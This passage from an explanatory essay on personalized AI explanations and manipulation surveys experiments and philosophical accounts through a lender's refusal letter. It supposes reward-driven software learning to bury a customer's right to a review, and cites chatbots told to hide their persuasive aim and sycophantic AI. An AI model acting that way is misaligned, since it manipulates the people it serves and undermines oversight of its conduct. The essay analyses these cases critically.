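| Films, second experiment (reviews read) | 2.72 | 3.31 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
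| Cameras (reviews read) | 2.38 | 3.27 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Short films (watched) | 3.51 | 3.21 | 1.78 | 1.69 |

People liked the personalized camera explanations significantly more, but their first ratings were significantly less accurate. They were also more willing to give a first rating, declining 1.6% of the time with personalized explanations and 16.7% of the time with the standard features.

The personalized explanations didn't oversell the cameras. The average first rating was 3.83 with them and 3.88 without, and both groups gave higher ratings after reading the reviews. So the tailoring failed to inform people, but it didn't exploit them. The later ratings may also partly reflect the reviewers' enthusiasm, since 326 of the 370 reviews were good.

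The last experiment avoided this problem by having 48 people watch up to three short films each. Personalization had no clear advantage in liking or accuracy. Many of the personalized explanations named actors, because participants had said actors mattered to them, but most people had never heard of the actors in these films. An explanation for a cartoon might name someone who had voiced a character.

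A third group in this experiment learned only whether each film was among the top 50 short films on the Internet Movie Database. Their average gap was 1.09, the smallest of the three. But they declined to give a first rating 28.9% of the time, compared with 11.4% for personalized explanations, and many of their ratings were near the middle of the scale. A first rating of 4 can be off by at most 3 points, while a rating of 1 or 7 can be off by 6. An explanation can therefore do well on this measure by giving people so little information that they avoid strong ratings or don't rate at all. Tintarev and Masthoff recommend checking how often people decline to answer as well as how large the gaps are.

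### Telling help from steering

In several of these experiments, people liked or trusted an explanation that didn't help them. Agreement with the AI is no better as a test, as a made-up example shows. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user sees it with one of three explanations:

| Explanation | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Total agreement | Her correct decisions |
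|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| Shows her how to check the answer | 68 | 7 | 75 | 91 |
| Matches her own criteria | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

An explanation that helps her check the AI leaves total agreement at 75, so a researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that it had no effect. The explanation that matches her criteria raises agreement to 100, but she makes more mistakes than before. To see the difference, a researcher has to count separately how often she follows right and wrong advice, as measures of appropriate reliance do. In *Selective Explanations*, a study of explanations fitted to human input, Lai and colleagues similarly argue that the goal should be to help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, not simply to increase trust.

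Confidence can mislead in the same way. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who labelled news articles with an AI's help followed its explanations and became more confident even when its answers differed from the reference labels. Explanations that pointed to explicit evidence of bias in an article influenced them more.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose judging an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a particular task. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, which found that adding an explanation didn't significantly improve the decisions.

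They also prove that an explanation is worthless to a perfectly rational person who already has the AI's prediction and all the facts behind it. A program computes the explanation from those facts and the prediction, so the explanation can't contain anything new. If it helps a doctor, it must help them use information that was already there. The proof doesn't apply to Mara, because she doesn't know the lender's rule and learns something new from reading about the 40% limit.

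A lender could use this approach to test its letters. Suppose 10 of every 100 refusals result from a mistake. A good letter would lead most of those 10 people to ask for a review, but few of the other 90. If the letter played down the right to a review, hardly anyone would ask, and most of the mistakes would go uncorrected.

Appropriate reliance still can't show whether the reasons in an explanation are true. Li and Yin's helpful explanations made people more accurate in three tasks, so they would do well on this measure, but they were false, and you can find that out only by comparing them with the model.

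### When there is no correct answer

All of these tests require knowing which decisions were right. Guo and colleagues say explicitly that their method works only where a true state of the world can be defined. That is easy for income, which is either above $50,000 or not. But whether a news article is biased is partly a matter of judgement, so a person who disagrees with the reference label hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

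Even when the facts are clear, the best decision may depend on what someone values. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. Doing the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1. If the patient has a 20% chance of having the disease, the biopsy scores 0.2 on average, so it is the better choice if skipping it scores 0.1 but not if skipping it scores 0.5. An explanation that persuades the doctor to go ahead would count as help in the first case and as harm in the second. The score for skipping depends on how much the particular patient minds an unnecessary biopsy, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

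Mara has the same problem when she chooses between lower payments and longer hours. The lender can work out which option costs less, but not how much she values an evening with her daughter. The most natural test is to ask her a year later whether she is happy with her choice.

Her answer would be useful but hard to interpret. She would know what working longer hours was like, but not what the alternative would have been like. Similarly, someone who turns down a film because of an explanation never gives it a second rating, so a company with ratings only from people who watched the film can't detect this kind of mistake. Tintarev and Masthoff could detect such mistakes because they had people try the items whatever their first rating was.

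An explanation can also change the standard a person uses later. Suppose a shop tells a customer about a camera's zoom, and she then judges the camera mainly by its zoom. Her ratings before and after using it may match closely because the explanation influenced both. Researchers could check for this by telling some customers about the zoom and others about the weight, then asking them all to rate the camera after a few months of use. If those who heard about the zoom were happier, the explanation would have had a lasting effect on their opinions. But the ratings wouldn't show whether the shop had taught them to appreciate a good feature or distracted them from the camera's weight.

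## Where accounts of manipulation draw the line

A shop that praises a camera's zoom may be teaching its customer or manipulating her, depending on what manipulation is, and her later ratings won't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but that it isn't clear whether all influence in between counts. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation depends on what the listener can see, what the speaker is trying to do, or who benefits.

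### Hidden influence

A car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late can persuade them with overtime pay or coerce them by threatening to fire them. Either way, they know what she is doing and can take it into account. But if she has no power to fire anyone, her threat works only because they don't know that. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions. They think this explains why people who discover it later feel played.

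Susser and colleagues imagine that you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and they compare two groups of friends. One group, wanting company, parades martinis in front of you until you give in. The other knows that you worry about your weight and shares articles about the calories in alcohol, expecting you to see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues count only the second group as manipulators, even though they led you to the better decision, because you didn't know they were trying to influence you.

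In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three philosophers add that manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people decide. *Online Manipulation* treats this as the usual way to manipulate someone, but strictly requires only that the influence be hidden.

The main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. In one of Sunstein's test cases, a father asks his adult child to visit, adding that he spent years raising the child and may not live much longer. The child may see exactly what he is doing, feel guilty anyway, and go. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who can't resist such pressure has been coerced, and someone who can resist but gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. This is hard to accept, because the father hasn't threatened anything, and offering his child a bad reason because it will work is what people mean by a guilt trip. More plausibly,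 they also suspect that people who visibly tempt others or make them feel guilty are usually trying to hide it and failing.

Sunstein has also asked how much a speaker must reveal, such as whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packs must explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues say no, because smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to use the pictures to drive smokers to drink, that guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. So a speaker's duty to reveal depends on what listeners can safely assume. A pupil expects her teacher to pick examples that suit her, whereas Mara doesn't expect her lender to pick wording that suits her reluctance to complain.

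### Inducing a mistake

Robert Noggle explains the guilt trip differently. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), he describes manipulation as trying to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an irrational desire or an inappropriate emotion. He now calls this the Mistake Account. What counts as faulty usually depends on the speaker's own standards. The father manipulates his child if he tries to cause more guilt than he thinks the child deserves. If the child has ignored him for years and he thinks some guilt is fitting, he is only pointing out that the child has reason to feel it.

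This improves on the older idea that manipulation bypasses reason, which makes every emotional appeal look suspect. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that an emotion can be a rational response, as when someone is upset by an injustice. Noggle doubts that Churchill's wartime speeches were manipulative just because they stirred people. He contrasts them with a politician who opposes immigration because immigrants might vote for the other party but tells voters to fear immigrants as criminals. The politician fails a test proposed by the political theorist Keith Dowding, which requires speakers to offer only the reasons that convinced them.

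Jongepier and Klenk retell a counterexample to the mistake account from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. The voters' beliefs about the environment are true and their reasons are good, but she still seems to have manipulated them. A defender of the mistake account can answer that the voters were wrong about her, because they thought she would protect the environment even when it was unpopular. If she would in fact do so to keep her reputation, the case for calling her manipulative is much weaker.

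Noggle raises two other problems himself. Dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, so it is unclear whose opinion of its reasons should count. A lender's letter could have the same problem if a lawyer thought the wording was fair and a manager knew that it deterred complaints. The account also covers tricks, which change how people see their options, but not traps, which remove some of those options. If Mara's lender accepted requests for a review only by post and within three days, she could understand the rule perfectly and still miss the deadline.

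### Indifference to reasons

According to Michael Klenk, manipulators choose a means of influence because it works, and don't care whether it shows people the reasons they have. They needn't want anyone to make a mistake. *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (Klenk, 2020) argues that the algorithms that select posts for social media manipulate users in this sense. Klenk used to call such influence "careless", but *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are clever schemers. His examples of manipulators include people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They needn't want anyone to believe it, but they don't share it to inform anyone either.

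We can apply this account by asking what the speaker would have said if a worse reason had worked better. Gorin's politician counts as a manipulator because she would have dropped her good arguments as soon as the polls favoured bad ones. The father counts too if he would have said whatever got his child to visit, and neither of them has to hide anything to be manipulative.

The account may cover too much. A parent who distracts a crying toddler with a toy isn't trying to reveal reasons. Neither is a politician who skilfully silences a heckler instead of having security remove him, an example from Allen Wood that Jongepier and Klenk describe. A defender of the account can accept that both are manipulation but deny that manipulation is always wrong. Sunstein likewise defines manipulation before asking when it is wrong. But if harmless distraction counts as manipulation, showing that a lender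 manipulated Mara doesn't yet show that the lender did anything wrong.

### Using people as a mere means

In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland try to explain what makes manipulation wrong. They want an explanation that holds even if the manipulation fails, since otherwise nobody could criticize a campaign until someone had measured its effect. Personal data added little persuasive effect in the largest experiment on AI persuasion, so a view based only on effects might leave little to criticize.

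One account of manipulation adapts Pauline Kleingeld's reading of Kant, on which you use someone as a mere means if you don't make your use of them conditional, as a matter of principle, on their genuine consent. Happening to get their consent isn't enough. In the account's example, an invented firm called Oxbridge Analytica profiles voters to get a fascist elected. One voter, Frank, sincerely agrees because he supports the cause. The firm would have profiled him even if he hadn't agreed, so it used him as a mere means, as it did the other voters.

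Jongepier and Wieland list eleven ways of failing to care about consent, such as keeping people uninformed, pressuring them and tricking them. Another is making someone's opportunity to protest harder to notice or use. Mara's lender did this when it put her right to a review in small print on page three.

A surprise party seems to be a counterexample, because the hosts can't ask for consent without spoiling it. Jongepier and Wieland reply that nobody has to ask when it is clear enough that the person would agree, but they warn companies against assuming this about strangers online. They find it harder to answer the objection that even asking for consent can be wrong, as when someone asks the first woman who enters a meeting whether she would agree to make the coffee. Perhaps some ways of treating people are simply wrong, and consent is a distraction. They admit that they disagree about how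 to answer this.

Their account also doesn't separate manipulation from other wrongs, since a thief doesn't care about the owner's consent either. It therefore explains why manipulation is wrong better than it defines manipulation.

### Whose interests the message serves

The simplest test comes from *Is There a Difference Between Good and Bad Online Election Targeting?* (Stanton, 2018), written at the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Persuaders and manipulators both convince people that a position advances those people's own agenda, but in manipulation it really advances only the manipulator's.

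This account focuses on harm to the listener, and it fits many typical cases. But it wouldn't count as manipulators a liar whose lie happens to benefit voters or the friends who secretly steered you away from martinis. Jongepier and Klenk add that harm can't distinguish manipulation from coercion, which usually harms people too.

Stanton's own examples show differences in honesty and consent, but they don't show whose policies better served voters' interests. In 2012, Barack Obama's campaign had an app that scanned supporters' Facebook friends, with the supporters' permission, and suggested whom to contact. In 2016, Cambridge Analytica, working for Donald Trump, bought data from a developer who had told people that a personality quiz was for academic research. Stanton criticizes Obama's campaign mildly, because the friends hadn't agreed, and Trump's severely.

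### The same five cases

The table applies the accounts to five cases. Most of these are not verdicts that the philosophers themselves have given.

- A tutor compares a growing debt to a snowball because the learner can't follow the formula.
- The lender tells Mara that it refused her loan to protect her daughter's education, which played no part in the decision.
- The lender words its refusal to discourage her from asking for a review, without saying anything false.
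- A company secretly alters an AI's explanations so that users make more accurate decisions, as Li and Yin did in an experiment.
- A candidate who wants more police sends each voter a true argument chosen by personality profile. Anxious voters read about a rise in burglaries, and outgoing voters read that extra patrols would let a street festival reopen. The candidate believes both arguments.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Indifference | Mere means | Listener's interests |
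|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's analogy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Invented reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether accepting the refusal is good for her |
| Letter that deters a review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless users agreed to it | No |
| True message chosen by profile | Yes | No | Depends on how the campaign chose it | Depends on whether it respects voters' choice | Depends on whether the policy is good for them |

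The tutor is not manipulative on any of the accounts, since the learner knows that someone is teaching her and the tutor chose the analogy because it shows why the debt grows. The letter that deters a review is manipulative on every account, for different reasons. It exploits a weakness that Mara doesn't know the lender has spotted. It gives her the impression that the matter is closed, which the lender knows is false. And she gains nothing from staying silent, since a review requires little of her and might correct an error.

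Only the interests test leaves it unclear whether the invented reason is manipulative. If the lender counted Mara's debts correctly and the loan would have ruined her, she might benefit from believing the story. Sunstein describes a similar case from the Second World War, in which a pastor comforted American soldiers by telling them that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese ones. John Rawls, who was there, was angry because he assumed the pastor knew this was false. The sermon may have made some soldiers feel better, but Sunstein thinks the pastor treated them with contempt. A test based only on who benefits can't explain that complaint.

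The interests test gives a different result from all the others for the altered explanation. Users made better decisions, but they believed something false about how the AI worked, and nobody had asked them. The practical disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Susser and colleagues accept that a greater benefit can justify manipulation, though they would still count the secrecy against it. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives even people who care only about welfare a reason for caution: outsiders usually know less about someone's situation than that person does. This reason is weak when the task is to guess a stranger's income, but much stronger when Mara is choosing between extra shifts and time with her daughter.

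The accounts disagree most about the campaign message. Susser and colleagues judged Cambridge Analytica's methods manipulative partly because voters were unlikely to know that anyone had tailored the advertisements or how, and the people who receive this message are unlikely to know either. But on the mistake account, the message isn't manipulative as long as the figures on burglaries don't frighten people more than they should.

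On Klenk's account, it matters how the campaign chose its messages, even if voters would receive the same advertisement regardless. The campaign might have asked what a worried person would want to know about policing, or it might have tested fifty messages and sent whichever got the most clicks.

Jongepier and Wieland accept that targeting can show respect for voters' concerns, though they think it rarely will. They discuss two experiments by Zarouali and colleagues, who used people's writing to classify them as introverts or extraverts and then showed them political advertisements. In one, introverts responded more strongly to a message that the country's safety was at stake, and extraverts to a message that the country was safer than ever. A party that sent both messages would be misleading someone. Neither experiment compared the tailored messages with a generic one.

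The candidate's two arguments are compatible, which removes that problem. But Jongepier and Wieland describe another, which they call the chameleon effect. Each voter sees a party devoted to a different issue, although no single promise is false. If anxious voters see twenty advertisements about burglary, they may reasonably conclude that crime is the candidate's first priority. If it isn't, they have made a mistake, and the candidate probably expected them to. The mistake account implies that one such advertisement isn't manipulative, which seems right because voters know that candidates lead with whatever might appeal to them, but the account may still count the whole campaign as manipulative.

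Sunstein doubts that one definition can cover all manipulation, and offers two of his own. In Jongepier and Klenk's book, Anne Barnhill suggests asking what worries people when they call an influence manipulative, and whether they are right to worry. These questions make the table easier to use. For example, a regulator could respond to secrecy by requiring disclosure, but disclosure wouldn't be enough if the problem were a false reason.

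### An idealized picture of voters

Kreiss (2017), in *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion*, thinks the worry about microtargeting by campaigns is exaggerated. He argues that scholars compare it with an ideal democracy, in which well-informed citizens weigh policies and consider the general interest. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels call this ideal the "folk theory" of democracy. They argue that people mostly vote according to their party and the social groups they identify with.

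If that is right, microtargeting has less reasoning to corrupt. Kreiss also cites Eitan Hersh's research on data used by the Democratic Party, which found that campaigners have great difficulty persuading voters. The data included hundreds of points on each person, but a few publicly available facts, such as party and past turnout, did far more to predict how people would vote. Campaigns therefore often target people who already support them and ask them to volunteer, donate or vote. One of Hillary Clinton's advertisements invited people to wish her a happy birthday, which seems unlikely to deceive anyone.

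Kreiss suspects that critics also assume advertising affects other people more than it affects them. The experiments on personalized messages mostly support his doubts about advertising's power, although they tested persuasion, not turnout.

The main accounts of manipulation don't depend on citizens being ideal. Susser and colleagues say that nobody is free of influence. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they describe people as part authors of their own lives, who can still treat their own reasons as the ones that count. A woman who always votes for her union's party and never reads a manifesto can still object if the party tells her it will protect her job and tells her employer the opposite. Kreiss acknowledges the concern about candidates who say different things to different people, but thinks candidates use targeting far more often to build a sense of belonging. He may be right about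 the frequency, but that doesn't excuse the candidates who do mislead voters this way.

His argument also depends on features of elections that private decisions lack. Voters hear from opponents and journalists, and most already favor a party. Mara gets one letter from one lender, and nobody else is likely to tell her what it left out.

Kreiss raises a different worry, that microtargeted advertisements may over time teach people that their opponents are illegitimate and that compromise is betrayal. None of the five accounts deals with this well, because advertisers can send such messages openly and sincerely to people who are glad to hear them.

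### Manipulation without intention

Suppose a lender uses software to write refusal letters, and the software gets a higher score whenever a case closes without a review. It tries many wordings. With one, 8 in 100 applicants ask for a review, and with another, only 5 do. The software settles on the second, which puts the right to a review in small print on page three, although nobody at the lender asked for that.

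Some philosophers would say that nobody manipulated the applicants. Marcia Baron points out that it sounds odd to apologize for unintentionally manipulating someone. She thinks a manipulator must intend to get the other person to do something, but needn't think of it as manipulation. Kate Manne allows the motive to be unconscious, as with a woman who keeps giving extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, but software may have no motives at all.

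In another chapter of the same book, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson look for a way to decide such cases without first settling whether machines have minds. They begin by showing that theories that consider only the effect on the listener count too many things as manipulation. Jane has a superstitious fear of stepping on cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, feels afraid and walks around it. The mud has given her a false belief and a groundless fear, but it hasn't manipulated her.

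Another proposed condition is that a feature of a person or machine counts as manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in the relevant way helps explain why it is there. Small print that is in a letter because it reduces requests for a review meets this condition. Mud on a pavement doesn't, even if it frightens people, because that isn't why it is there.

If a printing fault deleted the paragraph about reviews, the effect on Mara would be the same, but it wouldn't be manipulation. Nor would it be manipulation if software deleted the paragraph because it got higher scores for shorter letters, though that would still be a serious defect. An auditor could distinguish these cases by retraining the software without the reward for closing cases. If the retrained software stopped using small print, the original had probably chosen it because it deterred people.

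The five accounts treat the software differently:

- Susser and colleagues require intention, so the software isn't a manipulator. But they also speak of "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A lender that rewards software for closing cases, and never reads the letters, might be engaged in one.
- On the mistake account, a manipulator usually has to regard the listener's new belief or feeling as faulty, which software without opinions can't do. The definition in Noggle's 2025 book, influence that works by introducing a mistake, may leave more room for machines.
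- Klenk's account fits the software best, because it chose the wording for its effect and nothing in its score depended on showing applicants their reasons. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* requires only that influence be non-accidental, so that one account can cover people, groups, recommender systems and generative AI.
- Jongepier and Wieland would look at the lender's attitude. They discuss a party that pays an advertiser a bonus for extra votes and doesn't ask how it gets them. If the party is indifferent or deceiving itself, its ignorance is no excuse. The lender is in much the same position.
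- On Stanton's test, the letter serves the lender's agenda at Mara's expense, whatever the software is like. But she also says that manipulation relies on deception, and it is unclear whether software can deceive without meaning to.

Pepp and colleagues consider two other ways to talk about manipulative machines. One is to treat "manipulate" as a useful figure of speech, as when a detective says that a crime scene "suggests" a struggle. The other, which they find most promising, is to choose the concept of manipulation that best serves our purposes. If the purpose is to find and stop repeated, systematic harm, requiring intention would be awkward, because regulators would have to make unreliable judgements about what people were thinking. The EU's ban on manipulative AI already works partly this way.

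If manipulation doesn't require intention, it is harder to say who is to blame. If a manager told the software to hide the right to a review, the manager is clearly at fault. If the software found the wording by trial and error, the lender may only have been negligent, at least until someone noticed that requests for reviews had fallen from 8 in 100 to 5. If the lender kept the wording after that, it could no longer say that nobody had chosen the wording.

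## Disclosure, warnings and comparing versions

A lender that knows its wording deters complaints could disclose this and keep the wording. Suppose Mara's refusal letter ended, "We wrote this letter for customers who rarely contest decisions. Fewer of them ask for a review when we word it this way." If she read the notice, the influence would no longer be hidden, so on Susser and colleagues' account it would no longer be manipulation. But her right to a review would still be on page three, and if she didn't ask for one, she would still lose the chance to correct a mistake.

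Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi argue in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation* that manipulation is just as likely to happen and do harm when someone has declared it. By their definition, even a correct explanation can manipulate if it serves a goal other than the one the user agreed to, and announcing a goal doesn't mean the user has agreed to it. Experiments on whether people resist manipulation once they know about it have had mixed results so far.

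### Warnings on targeted advertisements

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested warnings on real political advertisements that British Facebook users had seen. A language model scored each advertisement by how much it would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. The participants were all unusually high or low on this trait. Each rated 15 advertisements, ten that fit their personality and five that didn't. Five of the ten that fit, picked at random, came with a popup that stayed on the screen until closed. In the last two studies, the popup warned that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", probably because of psychological microtargeting.

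The table shows the results on a five-point scale of persuasiveness.

| Study | Participants | Advantage of advertisements that fitted | Reduction from the popup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Only the reduction in Study 2b was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the popup had no meaningful effect in any study, because each result was reliably within 0.126 points of zero. That margin is wide compared with the whole advantage, which was about 0.15 to 0.2 points. A popup that removed 0.12 points could meet this standard, even though it would have cancelled 70% of the advantage in Study 2b. The best estimates are that the popup removed 12%, 22% and 37% of the advantage, so it probably left most of it in place but may have been of some use.

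The design could also have reduced the measured benefit of a warning. In the last two studies, all participants read about microtargeting beforehand and knew that some targeted advertisements would have no popup, so they may have been wary of every advertisement. They also knew that the researchers had learned their personality from their survey answers, which people find less objectionable than covert tracking. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the popup as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

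### Warnings about an AI's motives

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) got a much larger effect from one paragraph of text. Their general warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. A specific warning also stated which answer the AI had been instructed to argue for.

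In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. The general warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 1.8 points out of 100 in the first study and 3.2 in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. The specific warning reduced it by 3.5 points, which was not detectably better than the general warning. Combining the studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). People's overall trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly.

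Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure in an experiment where 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot arguing for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points out of 100 when there was no notice, and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified the content as AI-generated. When people saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The label alone added little because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

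People who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more and thought worse of the campaign. But the instructions included an order to hide the chatbot's aim, and reading that may have put people off by itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of reading that order from the effect of learning which side the chatbot was on. A campaign whose instructions included no such order might lose less by publishing them.

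Neither experiment shows that warnings help people tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose a debt costs 27% a year and a customer thinks it costs 24%. An honest adviser would raise her estimate to 27%, but a warning that halves the adviser's influence leaves her at 25.5%. If a dishonest adviser tries to lower another customer's estimate from 27% to 24%, the same warning leaves that customer at 25.5%, so it reduces the harm from bad advice but also the benefit of good advice. Orchinik and Rand say future research should look for ways to make people more discerning, not merely more sceptical.

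Warnings have been less effective against an AI that agrees with its users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels that described the AI's sycophancy and its effects changed what people thought of the AI, but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. People may accept that a bias exists but doubt that it affects them. A label may also make them feel they understand the system, which can lead them to rely on it more.

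It may be easier to be on guard against an opponent than against someone who agrees with you. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results are weak evidence against this explanation, since they found no sign that disclosure worked differently for people who already supported the policy. But even those supporters knew that a campaign wanted something from them. If the explanation is right, warnings about tailoring will probably work less well, because a well-tailored message often feels more like agreement than like an argument.

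### Knowing that a message is tailored, but not how

"We tailored this letter to you" would be true of both the letter that works through Mara's figures and the one that hides her right to a review. Similarly, Wei and colleagues say of their own chatbot that telling people it can sense their heart rate may draw attention to the tactic without revealing when or how the chatbot adapted a particular reply.

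To correct for tailoring, a listener needs to know what the explainer changed, and by how much. In the earlier example based on Herman's formula, an applicant heard 20%, halfway between the model's 30% and the 10% she expected. If she knew the formula, she could undo the adjustment:

real figure = (1 + C) × figure she heard − C × figure she expected

C is the weight that the lender gave to her expectation. If C is 1, the real figure is 2 × 20 − 10, or 30%. If C is 0.5, it is 25%, and if C is 2, it is 40%. An applicant who knows only that the lender adjusted the figure can't tell which of these is right. If the lender left out a fact instead, she can't recover it with any formula.

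Sometimes the sender doesn't know how the tailoring works either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because someone had written them. A lender whose software found its wording by trial and error has no instructions to quote, but it could still disclose what it rewarded the software for. Mara would learn more from "Our software gets a higher score when a case closes without a review" than from any general notice about personalization.

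### Profiles that people can correct

A stronger remedy is to show people what the explainer assumes about them. Some computer tutors do this with an open learner model, which shows students the tutor's estimate of what they know. A student who sees a low estimate for compound interest can study it, or solve a problem to show that the estimate is wrong. A scrutable user model extends this idea to any profile that a person can inspect and change. *Explaining Review-Based Recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2020) describes a system by Wasinger and colleagues that recommended restaurant meals and let people adjust their recorded preferences for ingredients. Users found it easy to understand why the system had recommended a dish.

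Mara's lender could do this in three steps:

1. It shows her each entry, where it came from and what the lender uses it for. One might read, "Rarely contests decisions. Source: two earlier refusals, no reply. Use: deciding where to put the paragraph about reviews."
2. She corrects whatever is wrong, or forbids a particular use.
3. The lender writes the letter again and shows her what changed.

How an entry is used matters as much as what it says. If she saw only "rarely contests decisions", she might agree and move on. Being able to correct mistakes wouldn't help her either, because the entry is accurate, so she needs the power to forbid particular uses of it.

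The evidence on showing people their profiles is mixed. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler cite an experiment by Bilgic and Mooney in which people better predicted how much they would like an item when they saw which of their own past ratings had influenced the recommendation than when they saw how similar users had rated it. They also cite a study by Gedikli and colleagues in which film descriptions coloured by the user's own opinions seemed more transparent than plain ones but were slightly less effective. In Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler's own experiments with hotel recommendations, reactions to seeing a profile varied with traits such as how people usually make decisions. These systems recommended films and hotels, so the results are weak evidence on whether access to a profile protects someone from exploitation.

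Carrella and colleagues mention an experiment closer to that question. People who learned about their own personality before seeing advertisements became better at spotting the ones targeted to their personality. The experiment didn't test whether they also became harder to persuade.

### Notes about influence

Another proposal, which draws on the view that manipulators are indifferent to whether they reveal reasons, would attach notes to a language model's output describing how it influences the reader. There would be four kinds. For Mara's letter, they might read:

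- Informative: "The lender refused the loan because your debt payments are 46% of your income and the limit is 40%."
- Justificatory: "The lender set the limit because people above it defaulted more often."
- Causal: "The paragraph about reviews is on page three because fewer people ask for a review when it is there."
- Precautionary: "You may be less likely than other customers to question this decision, so check the figures before you accept it."

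The causal note would help Mara most, but it is also the one the lender has least reason to write honestly. A language model that writes a misleading letter can also write a misleading note about it. In Li and Yin's experiments, people rated altered explanations about as highly as standard ones, so Mara probably couldn't tell a false note from a true one. Carli and colleagues warn that an explanation can be a tool of manipulation, and this applies to a note explaining the letter as well as to the letter.

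The proposal is still preliminary, but an auditor could test a causal note fairly easily by changing only Mara's history of complaints, generating the letter again, and checking whether the paragraph about reviews moved.

### One record with a tailored gloss

The lender could instead separate what it must tell everyone from what it adapts. It would first produce a record with the same headings for every applicant, and then add a gloss, a plain commentary suited to the reader. Each line of the gloss would sit beside the line of the record that it explains. For Mara, the result might look like this:

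| Heading | Common record | Gloss for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refused. | We can't offer you this loan at the moment. |
| Rule | Debt payments may be at most 40% of income. There are no exceptions. | Of every 100 you earn, up to 40 can go to debts. |
| Figures | Payments 1,380 a month (list attached). Income 3,000. Result 46%. | You pay 46 of every 100. Please check the list for any debt you have already paid off. |
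| What would change the decision | Payments of 1,200 or less, income of 3,450 or more, or a combination that gives 40%. | You could pay 180 a month less, earn 450 more, or do half of each. |
| Not used | Savings, family circumstances, past complaints. | Your savings for your daughter played no part in this decision. |
| Review | Anyone can ask a member of staff to check the decision, free of charge. | You can ask by phone. You don't need to find a mistake first. |

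The letter that exploited Mara relied on her reluctance to complain. In the note explaining the last line, the lender uses the same fact about her to remove an obstacle.

A gloss passes the check if every reason in it appears in the record, nothing in it contradicts the record, and it leaves out no line the reader needs. "We refused the loan to protect your daughter's education" fails because the record lists savings and family circumstances as not used. "We have closed your application" fails if the lender leaves the record's last line without a gloss. PONTE already checks its prose against a fixed set of facts, but someone would have to add the right to a review to those facts.

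A gloss can still steer applicants. The lender might add that most reviews don't change the decision, which could be true but would discourage people who should ask for one. Mara might also read only the gloss. To find out whether a gloss does harm, the lender could send some applicants the record alone and others the record with the gloss, then compare how many people with mistakes in their files ask for a review. The record itself could also be misleading, especially when the lender uses a complicated model and can choose among many explanations. In that case, the lender would have to choose its method before producing any records, as Hinns and colleagues recommend.

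### Laying the versions side by side

A record makes it possible to check one letter. Another test is to collect every version of a message and ask whether any recipient who read them all would feel deceived.

Carrella and colleagues describe the complaint that microtargeting lets a party pledge different things to different voters on the same issue, so some of the pledges must be insincere. Opponents can't check or challenge a pledge that only the sender and the recipient have seen.

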